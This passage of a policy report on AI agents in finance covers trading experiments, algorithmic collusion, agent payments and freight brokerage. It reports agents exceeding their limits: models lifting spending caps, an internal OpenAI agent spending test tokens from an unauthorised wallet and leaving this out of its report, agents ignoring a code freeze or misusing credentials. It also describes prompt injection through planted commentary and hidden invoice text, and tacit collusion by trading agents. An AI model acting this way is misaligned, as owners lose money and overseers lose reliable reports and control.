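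Hansen and Lee also changed the colours, so that red was the good signal and green the bad one. The instructions explained this, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Other traders would easily profit from a single trader with this quirk, but if half the market used the same model, an unusual signal could make that half trade the wrong way.

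### Smaller bubbles

A bubble is a rise in price far above an asset's value, often followed by a crash. Economists have produced bubbles in laboratories since the 1980s, even when participants had enough information to work out the asset's value. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran one of these experiments with people and with language models. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, while cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. A share was worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend of 0.7 equaled the interest on 14 in cash.

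Each model traded in three markets against 19 copies of itself, and people traded in 19 separate markets. The distances below are the square roots of the average squared errors that Henning and colleagues report.

| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to value |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to value |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell below value, then recovered |
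| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a crash |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble, then a crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| People | 20.7 | Large bubbles |

All six models did far better than people, but the task suited them, since a single division gives the share's value and their training data may have described such experiments. A real company's value depends on profits that nobody can know in advance. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets in which all six models traded together. Prices stayed close to 14 in two of them, but the third produced a bubble, so a mixture of models does not guarantee stable prices.

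In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a more realistic exchange with an order book, the list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The traders were copies of GPT-4o with different roles, such as value investor, speculator or market maker (a trader who earns money by always offering both to buy and to sell). They followed their assigned strategies even when this lost them money.

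In two of the simulations, a share worth $28 started at the wrong price. The price climbed towards $28 when it started at $14, but stayed well above $28 for all 15 rounds when it started at $56. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents corrected underpricing better than overpricing. But two of the eight agents had instructions to be optimistic and none had instructions to be pessimistic. The exchange also banned short selling, which is selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price. These choices may explain the result as well as anything about GPT-4o does.

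### When similar agents share an error

The herding experiment gives every trader a separate signal, which makes independent judgment very valuable. Suppose 101 traders each follow a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, the chance that most are wrong is less than one in 10,000. If all 101 traders read the same signal, they are all wrong 30% of the time. These traders haven't copied each other, so they aren't herding by the usual definition, but the effect on the price is at least as bad as if they were.

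*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's trades into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its value, and so pushes the price towards the value. The remainder, which includes reactions to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion, may be reasonable but can move the price away from the value.

If the remainders are independent, one agent's excess buying tends to cancel another's excess selling. If they are correlated, some of the error survives however many agents there are. With $N$ agents, the variance of the average remainder is

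$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single agent and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the second stays the same.

To estimate these quantities, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the price gap, recent trends, volatility and analysts' views. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 never averages out. Averaging ten models with this correlation reduces the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.0021 for ten independent models. Even an unlimited number of correlated models would reduce it only about as much as two independent traders would. The survey *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

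The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by general tests of knowledge and reasoning and by users' ratings. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds up, a bank can't get an independent second opinion just by buying a model from another supplier.

The evidence for it is fairly thin. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which lowers their correlation with every other model. Two models that respond sensibly to the same analyst's report will also have correlated remainders, even if neither has made an error.

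Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with a single asset, whose value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The traders were copies of one language model mixed with noise traders, simple programs that buy and sell at random. The language-model agents saw a noisy but honest estimate of the value. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the value when the market had more language-model agents. In markets without noise traders, the average pricing error was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded more cautiously when it saw a gap between price and value.

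In a further experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of commentary each round. When the commentary was ordinary and mixed, the agents still priced the asset better than noise traders did. But when all eight pieces falsely claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose with the number of agents. In markets made up entirely of agents, it reached five to seven times the error with noise traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with the ordinary commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, which is worse than chance.

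The false commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect may come from the agents obeying planted text, much as in a prompt injection. Lopez-Lira's agents had a similar weakness, as they kept to losing strategies because they were instructed to.

Ross and colleagues call their overall finding a "capability paradox", in which better individual models can make the whole market riskier. Their market simulations support only part of this, showing that many copies of one model do well with good information and very badly with shared false information. Each market contained only one model, so the simulations don't test whether greater similarity between different models would increase the damage. For that claim, Ross and colleagues rely on the formula and the 64 scenarios.

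### Collusion without communication

In all of these experiments, a wrong price is a failure for at least some of the agents. But agents can also profit from keeping prices wrong. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few well-informed traders know what an asset is worth and others don't. The informed traders earn money by buying when the price is too low and selling when it is too high. But each order moves the price towards the asset's value, which reduces the profit on all their orders.

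An informed trader therefore has a reason to hold back, and a group of them has an even stronger one. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) calculate orders and profits for two traders in a simpler version of this market. Competing traders each order 0.71 units for every unit by which the asset's value differs from its average. As a cartel, they would each order 0.53 units and earn 12.5% more, but each would be tempted to trade more heavily while the other held back.

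Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated long-run payoff, $Q(s,a)$, for every combination of a situation $s$ and an action $a$. Here the situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, and the action is the size of the order. After each trade, the program updates one entry in the table:

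$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the latest experience, which is the profit $r$ plus the table's highest payoff estimate for the next situation $s'$, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. The weight on the latest experience is $\alpha$. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training goes on.

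The programs could not communicate, were not told to cooperate and did not know who else was trading. They still learned to trade less aggressively across a wide range of market conditions, and earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues identified two mechanisms that produce this behavior.

The first is a price trigger. When random trading is low and many investors ignore news, the last price shows whether all the programs traded cautiously. The programs learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. If one trades aggressively while the others are cautious, the price moves sharply and the others respond by trading aggressively too, which wipes out the extra profit. This works like the punishment that holds a human cartel together, although the programs only learned which orders were most profitable after which prices.

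The second mechanism is a learning error, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. It arises when there is so much random trading that prices reveal little about what the other programs did. Suppose a large order earns either 50 or −30, with equal probability, for an average of 10, and a small order always earns 8. The program has correctly estimated both averages, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. To keep the sum short, ignore future payoffs. One bad result cuts the estimate for the large order to

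$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-30) = 6,$$

which is less than 8, so the program switches to small orders and may never try the large one again. A good result would have raised the estimate to 14, but then the program would have kept placing large orders until a run of worse results corrected it. Bad luck can therefore put a program off large orders for good, while the effect of good luck wears off. When all the programs make this error, they all hold back, and they all profit.

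Dou and colleagues describe the price trigger as collusion through "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning as collusion through "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less informative and make it harder for other investors to trade without moving the price. But less random trading strengthens the price trigger and weakens over-pruning, so a reform that makes prices easier to read could reduce one kind of collusion and encourage the other. Dou and colleagues describe the work as a qualitative proof of concept. All of their programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, which they say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it.

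The word "collusion" is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. This is a reasonable legal point, since legal cases mostly depend on evidence of agreements and communication, but investors can get a worse price even without an agreement. Tran and Yu instead call an outcome a cartel only if the other traders punish anyone who deviates from it, which would rule out over-pruning.

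The right remedy depends on the cause. A regulator might break up a punishment scheme by hiding the information that triggers it, but this would not affect programs that hold back because they have learned inaccurate estimates of the payoffs. Those programs need better training, which their owners have no reason to provide while the error is profitable.

### Do language models collude too?

Results about Q-learning programs do not necessarily apply to agents built on language models. A Q-learning program starts with no information about the market, takes only numbers as input and may need millions of rounds of trial and error. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about markets, can follow written instructions and can trade sensibly in the first round. Its weights usually stay fixed while it trades, and it rarely tries actions that seem pointless. It is therefore less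 likely to discover a punishment scheme by accident, but it could in principle derive one from the material about cartels in its training data.

Tran and Yu tested both kinds of trader. They copied a running simulation, forced one trader in the copy to deviate, and compared the other traders' behavior in the two versions. Because both versions used the same random numbers as far as possible, any large difference came from the forced move. Their Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel, but the others did not punish the trader that deviated, which fits over-pruning.

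In Tran and Yu's simulated trading market, language models punished rivals only when told to, and they earned no more than competing traders would. Some models seemed to behave like a cartel only because they placed similar orders whether the market was busy or quiet. Qwen3-8B, for instance, appeared extremely competitive when there was little other trading and more collusive than a full cartel when there was a lot.

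Tran and Yu found more signs of collusion in a game where two firms set prices for a product. GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cut in full, and ended up with cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. They also trained small language models by reinforcement learning against a scripted rival that often undercut them, and the models learned to match the cuts. In only four of nine training runs, two copies of the same trained model held prices high against each other and made a 10% price cut unprofitable.

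The agents' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some openly available models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. A compliance department that searched agents' notes for threats would flag some harmless agents and miss any that had learned to match prices without writing about it.

Tran and Yu caution that their findings "should not be read as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe". They tested few of the most capable models, and none with the tools that a firm's agent would have. Communication may also affect whether agents collude. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which seller agents colluded more when they could message each other. When Tran and Yu gave one model a short message channel in their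 trading market, it mostly proposed acting together but never punished anyone.

### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains some of the disagreement. In the bubble experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 traded the same asset with the same prompt, but only Grok-2 produced a bubble. An average over several models can hide such differences, and it goes out of date quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept prices almost perfect in one experiment and misread every red and green signal in another, while its successor read the colours correctly.

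Instructions also matter, especially specific ones. A general request to maximise profit had little effect, but agents advised on when to herd did so in nearly half of their decisions. Firms therefore have some control over their agents, but if many firms use the same prompt, or buy the same product with a prompt built in, their agents could behave alike even if the underlying models differ.

Shared information probably matters most. The encouraging results all come from markets where traders had separate signals, had an honest estimate of the asset's value, or could easily calculate it. The worst result comes from a market where all the agents read the same false commentary. More agents would therefore tend to make prices more accurate on ordinary days, but much less accurate when they all believe something false.

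Trading agents could still reduce pricing errors on average. Suppose they halve the error on ordinary days (an invented figure) and multiply it by six on bad days, the middle of the range that Ross and colleagues found. The average error falls as long as fewer than about one day in 11 is bad. But even then, a rare disaster could bankrupt a firm, and the number of bad days isn't fixed, because anyone who learns what the agents read can try to plant a false story there and trade against them.

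Using a variety of models may reduce collusion more than it reduces shared errors. Tran and Yu cite a study in which language-model agents colluded less when they differed from one another. But different models can still make the same mistake if they all read the same false report.

### Project Logos and the limits of simulation

*Project Logos* (2026) is a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It will compare simulated asset managers that follow fixed rules with others that run on language models. The researchers want to see how the language-model managers interpret information, divide their money between investments and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project's page, last updated in June 2026, lists it as ongoing and reports no results.

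Project Logos may help explain the conflicting results because it can vary the information and constraints within a single set-up. But no simulation can show how likely these outcomes are in a live market, because that depends on things a simulation has to assume: how many agents trade, how much money they control, which models and prompts they use, and how often they all read the same false report.

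A simulated market also depends on assumptions about how other traders react. In the false-commentary experiment, the only other traders bought and sold at random. In a real market, a hedge fund that noticed the agents selling a sound company would probably buy its shares, which would push the price back up. But investors who had borrowed to buy the same shares might have to sell as the price fell, which would make it fall further. Other traders might also stop making offers. A simulation with one asset and a fixed pricing formula can't show which of these reactions would have the larger effect.

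Ross and colleagues could measure every error in their simulation because they had set the asset's correct value themselves, which no one can do in a live market. If many agents sold the same company's shares on the same day, an observer could not easily tell whether they had made the same mistake or correctly understood the same bad news. Regulators could tell more easily if trading records showed which orders came from agents, which models those agents used and what they had read.

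## Agents that can spend money

Few financial firms let an agent trade or make payments, but anyone can install a tool that lets an agent pay for things. Breeden noted in June 2026 that shoppers mainly used agents for recommendations and still completed the purchase themselves. The British department store John Lewis has reported that AI agents account for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

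Even a recommendation can lead a shopper to a fraudster. The shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed. Fraudsters then set up copies of the site, and a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shoppers. A person who pays by hand might notice that something is wrong, but a shopper whose agent completes the purchase may never see the site.

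### From instruction to dispute

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a printer cartridge for no more than £40. The purchase goes through up to five steps:

1. **Instruction.** The user tells the agent what to buy and sets the limit.
2. **Proof of authority.** The agent presents something that lets it use the money. With a card, this is the card number or a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions. With cryptocurrency, it is a digital signature made with a private key, the secret number that controls a wallet.
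3. **Check.** The shop sends a card payment to the bank that issued the card. The bank looks at the balance and at signs of fraud, and may ask the cardholder to confirm. A cryptocurrency wallet may apply limits of its own, but the network checks little beyond the signature and the balance.
4. **Settlement.** The card issuer approves the payment within seconds, and the money usually reaches the shop's bank a few days later. A cryptocurrency network records the transfer in a shared ledger, the blockchain, often within minutes.
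5. **Dispute.** If something has gone wrong, the user tries to get the money back.

The two kinds of payment differ most at the last step, although the difference depends on what went wrong.

| Problem | Card payment | Cryptocurrency transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The cartridge never arrives | The cardholder's bank can reclaim the money from the shop's bank, which is called a chargeback | The buyer has to persuade the seller to return the money |
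| A thief used the card or the private key | The bank normally refunds the cardholder | Usually nobody can reverse the transfer, though an exchange may freeze the money if it arrives there |
| The agent ordered the wrong cartridge from an honest shop | A refund depends mostly on the shop's returns policy | The same |

In the earlier cost calculation, the average loss from an uncaught error is the amount sent minus the amount recovered. If an agent's wrong payments average £200 and disputes recover three quarters of the money (invented figures), each error costs £50 on average. If nothing is recovered, each error costs £200, so the agent would have to make a quarter as many errors to keep the expected loss the same.

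Disputes about agents are also harder to judge than disputes about stolen cards, because a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a November conference, which PYMNTS covered in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If an agent spends £95 and the user says the limit was £40, the bank can't tell from its own records who is right.

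### Recording what the user agreed to

Technology companies have published standards for creating such a record before any money moves. Google released one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. Its first version records a user's consent in a "mandate", a digital document whose cryptographic signature reveals any later change. A user who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket and price, while a user who will be away signs one in advance that states what the agent may buy and any conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline. Another mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

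The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released in the same month, relies more on restricting the means of payment. Once the user confirms a purchase, the shop receives a token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time, so a thief could do little with it.

A signed mandate would settle the argument about the £40 limit, but it would not help if the instruction was badly worded. Nor would it help if a fake shop offered the right cartridge at the right price, because the agent would meet every condition in the mandate and still pay a fraudster.

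An agent also must not be able to override its limits. When researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, nine bypassed users' policies and lifted the spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The code freeze that Replit's agent ignored was similarly weak, because only an instruction enforced it. A bank or wallet provider can enforce a cap more reliably if the agent has no permission to change it.

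A cap on each purchase does not limit total spending. An agent limited to £40 per purchase could misread its own records and reorder the cartridge every hour, spending £960 a day without breaking the limit. A daily cap would stop this after one or two orders, and a list of approved shops would keep the agent away from most fakes.

### Counting payment tools

The number of public MCP servers that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, according to a UK AI Security Institute study by Stein. The institute developed the count during a trial monitoring project with Britain's financial authorities. A language model read each server's description, noted what its tools could and could not do, and classified its ability to make payments. Six human reviewers agreed with the model's classifications 83% of the time.

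The number of payment servers in the collection grew 34-fold, about as fast as the number of published tools of all kinds, which grew 36-fold. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that the rise in payment servers mostly reflects the spread of MCP rather than a particular interest in payments.

Classification errors could also affect the total. The model classified 1,578 of the study's 19,388 servers, about 8%, as payment servers. If it wrongly flagged just 2% of the servers that cannot make payments, more than 350 of the 1,578 would be errors.

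These figures don't measure how much money agents move. A server counts if any of its tools can make a payment, even if nobody has ever used it. Downloads of payment servers also rose, but they don't show actual use. The count also misses private systems inside companies, and an agent that uses a browser to pay on an ordinary shop's website may not need a payment server.

Stein proposes that future monitoring track agents' share of all transactions, and whether their payments are concentrated in particular markets or at particular times. Public code collections can't supply this information, but banks and payment companies could, though only if they can tell which payments come from agents.

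### Agents with their own wallets

Many of the new tools handle cryptocurrency, and Stein warns that this could increase risks to the whole financial system. Cryptocurrency transfers receive less regulatory oversight than bank payments and are harder to reverse, and agents could make them on a much larger scale.

An agent that holds the private key to a wallet can transfer the owner's money without going through a bank. Anyone who gains control of the agent, for example through a prompt injection, also gains control of the money. An agent can empty the wallet just as quickly by mistake.

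Stein cites reports that criminals have already manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Losses of that size could ruin a small business but would not disrupt a financial system. Stein acknowledges that the wider risks, such as an "agent bank run" in which many agents withdraw deposits at once, are mostly theoretical and have not yet happened.

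An incident at OpenAI shows that an agent can spend money without permission even when no criminal is involved. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to pay fees on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network, to test it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get free test tokens, then used a wallet that already held some. The model was not authorised to collect or spend them. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the model left the spending out of its report.

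The tokens had little real-world value, but the agent would have spent real money if it had done the same thing on the main Ethereum network. It behaved much like the agent at PocketOS, which also got stuck on a routine job and used a credential meant for something else.

The agent's failure to report the payments may matter more than the amount. An owner who relied on its report would not have known about them, but could have found them on the blockchain, where anyone can read the record of transfers. Owners of agents with wallets should check that record themselves and keep no more in the wallet than they can afford to lose. This limits the possible loss, provided the agent has no access to credit or other funds.

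### When an agent pays a fraudster

British law gives bank customers two main ways to recover money after a fraudulent transfer, and both assume that a person decided to pay. RUSI gives a hypothetical example in which a very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden text, and the agent pays the money into the fraudster's account. The owner never approved the payment or clicked on anything suspicious.

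The first way to recover the money is a refund for an unauthorised payment. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance without approving each payment. The bank can therefore argue that the owner authorised the transfer by giving the agent the job. The owner can reply that permission to pay invoices did not include permission to follow a fraudster's instructions.

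The second way is the reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The scheme has been compulsory since October 2024 and covers consumers, charities and microenterprises, so this business would qualify. But the rules describe a fraudster who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and in this case the fraudster manipulated software.

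| What happened | Refund as an unauthorised payment | Reimbursement for push payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A thief breaks into the owner's account and sends money | Normally yes | Does not apply |
| A fraudster persuades the owner to pay a false invoice | No, because the owner consented | Normally yes |
| A fraudster manipulates the owner's agent | Unclear | Unclear |
| The agent pays an honest supplier twice | Probably not | No, because there was no fraud |

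The last row covers a situation outside RUSI's case. Both sets of rules may help least when an agent makes an honest mistake, although a supplier paid twice would normally have to return the second payment.

There are good arguments for making the owner, the developer or the banks bear the loss. The owner chose the agent and decided how much authority to give it. The developer is best placed to make the agent resist manipulation. The banks can compare the name on an invoice with the name on the receiving account, and can delay a payment to an account the customer has never paid before. If owners always bore the loss, developers and banks would have less reason to prevent it, but if owners never did, they would have less reason to set sensible limits.

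The FCA's November 2026 expectations only partly settle who is responsible. Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for following the rules, whether the firm built its AI system or bought it. How this applies is fairly clear when a bank offers its own payment agent, but less clear when the customer brings an agent from a technology company that the FCA doesn't regulate.

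Some of those companies may need authorisation. The FCA warns that a business can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider, and that payment services, credit broking and financial advice are among the activities that may require its approval. A product can also come under regulation as it develops, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). For example, if an app that shows a user her bank balances and compares savings accounts gained the ability to move her money, its developer would have to reconsider whether it needs authorisation for the new function.

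### Consent to repeated purchases

People already consent to payments in advance when they agree to monthly subscriptions and to direct debits, which let a company collect varying amounts from their account. In those arrangements, the customer knows who will receive the money. But an agent told to keep the fridge full chooses the shop, the goods, the price and the date of each purchase for as long as the instruction lasts.

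The FCA's consumer guidance describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. Approving each transaction gives more protection but removes much of the convenience, and people who approve dozens of small purchases may soon stop reading the requests. Preset limits protect the consumer only if they are well chosen. The FCA has since published examples of good and poor practice for firms and stressed that agents need clear limits, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

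The Mills Review, published in July, called for authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. For the fridge, this could mean a limit of £80 a week at two named supermarkets, a way to cancel at any time, and a record that the supermarket and the bank can check. Cancelling is harder if the agent has already placed an order or passed part of the job to another agent.

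To check that an agent is authorised, a firm needs to know who authorised it and which agent it is dealing with. The review therefore discusses a digital identity for the person and a separate one for the agent. Britain has no official definition of an agent's identity, and the review did not propose one. Companies are starting to set their own standards, so an agent that one shop recognises may not be recognised by another.

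Existing security checks do not solve this. British rules require strong customer authentication for many online payments, which means the customer must provide two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint. An agent has no fingerprint, but it may pass the check if the customer gives it her password and access to the codes on her phone. The bank will then believe that she is making the payment herself. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects new rules on consent and authorisation for payments by agents.

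### Whether banks may refuse outside agents

Some banks are limiting AI agents' access to accounts without waiting for new rules. Several of Canada's largest banks have barred outside agents from online banking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that American banks are also restricting access because they worry about security, unauthorised transactions and liability. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned in October about "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

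Banks have a reasonable case. A bank that may have to refund a payment needs a way to find out whether the customer agreed to it, which is much harder if she has shared her password with an agent. But banks also have a commercial interest in keeping rivals' agents out, especially if they want customers to use their own. Breeden has warned of "walled gardens", where agents work only with certain companies' payment systems.

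According to Albu, the FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. The FCA has not told British banks to accept or reject outside agents, so a bank seems free to refuse them as long as it has thought about the effect on its customers.

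Banks' freedom to turn agents away has limits. Under Britain's open banking rules, a bank must generally let an authorised payment company start a payment from a customer's online account if the customer consents, unless the bank has good reason to suspect fraud or unauthorised use. A bank could therefore find it much harder to turn away an agent whose provider has this authorisation than one that logs in with the customer's password. Banks could also give agents limited access, such as letting them read balances but not move money, or letting them use a separate account with a small balance.

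In March 2026, Britain's FCA committed to considering whether payments by agents need new regulation. Payment Expert (2026) described this as a notable step beyond the FCA's usual practice of applying existing rules to new technology. In October, the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and how transactions are executed, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). It also intends to hold an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers, and the Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt.

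In the meantime, the FCA encourages consumers to find out what protection they would have if an agent's transaction went wrong. Nobody could yet give the business owner in RUSI's example a definite answer.

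## Freight brokerage: quoting, booking and tracking loads

Freight brokers let AI agents make commitments that most British financial firms still reserve for people. A quote is an offer to move goods at a stated price, and a booking commits the broker to pay a trucking company. The main public example is C.H. Robinson, an American broker that managed about 37 million shipments in 2025. It publishes plenty about its agents' speed but very little about their error rates.

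### What a broker does

The freight broker C.H. Robinson owns very little transport equipment. It connects 75,000 customers with more than 450,000 carriers, the companies that move the goods, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators. Carriers with fewer than 100 trucks move about 72% of its full truckloads. The carrier's contract is usually with the broker, so the broker has to pay the carrier and is responsible to the customer for the shipment.

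A freight broker earns the difference between what the customer pays and what the truck costs. C.H. Robinson (2026) reported that its North American road business charged customers $3.59 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and kept $469 million after paying for transport. That is about 13%, or $260 on a $2,000 load. If the truck costs 15% more than the broker assumed when quoting, the whole margin is gone. The company's cost per mile for full truckloads, excluding fuel surcharges, rose 29% in a year.

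### One load from email to invoice

Suppose a food company emails C.H. Robinson to ask the price of moving 20 pallets from Chicago to Dallas. *LeanAI* (May 2026), a C.H. Robinson company presentation, describes most of what happens next.

An agent reads the email, gets a price from the company's pricing engine and emails the quote back. The employees responsible for the customer set the pricing strategy beforehand and give feedback to improve it. The presentation calls this "human in the loop", but the agent sends the quote automatically, so human oversight is looser than if a person approved each action.

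The agent and the pricing engine can fail in different ways. The engine, a statistical model, might misjudge what trucks will cost that week. The agent might mistake Dallas, Texas, for Dallas, Georgia, and get a reasonable price for the wrong trip.

If the customer accepts, an agent turns the emailed order into a record in Navisphere, the company's shipping system. The broker then chooses a carrier based on its service record, available equipment and price. The presentation lists agents that assign carriers, while the annual report describes employees using Navisphere to choose them. Carriers can also book loads themselves online. It is unclear how often an agent chooses the carrier alone.

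Next, software picks and requests a pickup time, using settings that employees maintain for each location. For shipments that share a truck with other customers' goods, an agent contacts the carrier if nobody has confirmed the pickup. If the carrier replies with the time it collected the goods, the agent records it. If the goods weren't ready, the system works out what to do next and can hand the problem to a person. Other agents process documents and settle the bill.

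| Step | What agents do | Time the company claims | Feedback, and how soon it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | Read the request, get a price and reply | 32 seconds | The customer accepts or refuses, often the same day; the profit is clear only once a carrier has agreed a price |
| Order | Turn an email into an order | 90 seconds | Someone notices a wrong detail, perhaps only at pickup |
| Carrier choice | Help to match or assign a carrier | None given | The right truck arrives or doesn't, hours or days later |
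| Appointment | Choose and request a time | 1 minute | The warehouse confirms quickly, but whether the time works is clear only on the day |
| Tracking | Ask about the pickup and record the answer | None given | The next update or the delivery confirms or contradicts the record |
| Invoice | Handle documents and payment | None given | The customer pays or disputes the bill, often weeks later |

The last column is based on how the trade generally works, not on company data. The times are the company's own claims, and they don't show how many requests the agents handle this quickly or how many of the resulting quotes and orders are correct.

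### Why the paperwork came first

A broker's work consists almost entirely of messages, prices and records. Lack of access to software holds agents back in many offices, but C.H. Robinson runs most of its business on software it built, and its roughly 800 technology staff can connect an agent to it.

Conventional software already handled the more standardised part of the job. Navisphere connects to 44 outside business systems and can send prices straight to customers who use them. Emails were harder to automate because every customer writes them differently. Jason Traff, head of the logistics software company Shipwell, drew a similar distinction, saying that agents are good at adapting to new variables, while conventional AI automation is better at recognising patterns and applying complicated rules (S&P Global, 2025). He expected companies to give agents demand planning, truckload scheduling,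 bill auditing and cost analysis.

Mistakes in desk work are also easier to undo than mistakes in physical work. A broker can usually correct an order by email or phone until the truck leaves. A machine that loads the truck has to handle broken pallets and crowded docks, and it can crush the goods or a worker's foot.

TradeLanes, which sells software to exporters, uses agents more cautiously. According to S&P Global, its agents automatically alert exporters when a ship's schedule or the date for returning a container changes. The exporter still decides how to respond. Under the categories in the Bank of England's survey, this is decision support, while C.H. Robinson's quoting agents act within set limits. An agent that only sends alerts can still cause a loss if it misses a change and the container arrives too late for the ship.

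### Driverless trucks need stronger evidence

A driverless truck falls outside this report's definition of an AI agent, since its driving system is not a language model with tools. Because its errors can kill people, permission to operate it depends on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the truck is acceptably safe on particular roads and in particular conditions.

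Road tests alone can't supply that evidence. Large trucks in the United States have between one and two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive about 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below 1.5 per 100 million, by the same rule of three used for Utah's prescriptions. No company can do that before it gets permission, so a safety case also relies on simulations, closed tracks and engineering analysis.

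Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, completed a safety case for the route between Dallas and Houston before starting driverless deliveries there in spring 2025. Texas required no advance permit at the time, so the decision was largely Aurora's. Within weeks, the company put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora maintained that its system didn't need one. A broker, by contrast, can try out a quoting agent on a few customers and pay for any mistakes.

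### What C.H. Robinson claims

In McKinsey's interview *Discipline meets disruption*, C.H. Robinson's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, says the company has automated more than three million shipping tasks and saves 600 hours a day in handling orders. Both numbers are smaller than they sound. The tasks would cover less than a tenth of one year's shipments even if each belonged to a different shipment, and 75 people work 600 hours in an eight-hour day. The interview predates the latest results, so the totals have probably grown.

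The company's agent count is even less informative. It reported more than 30 agents in its February 2026 annual report and "hundreds" in its May presentation. It may have built many more in those three months or changed how it counts them.

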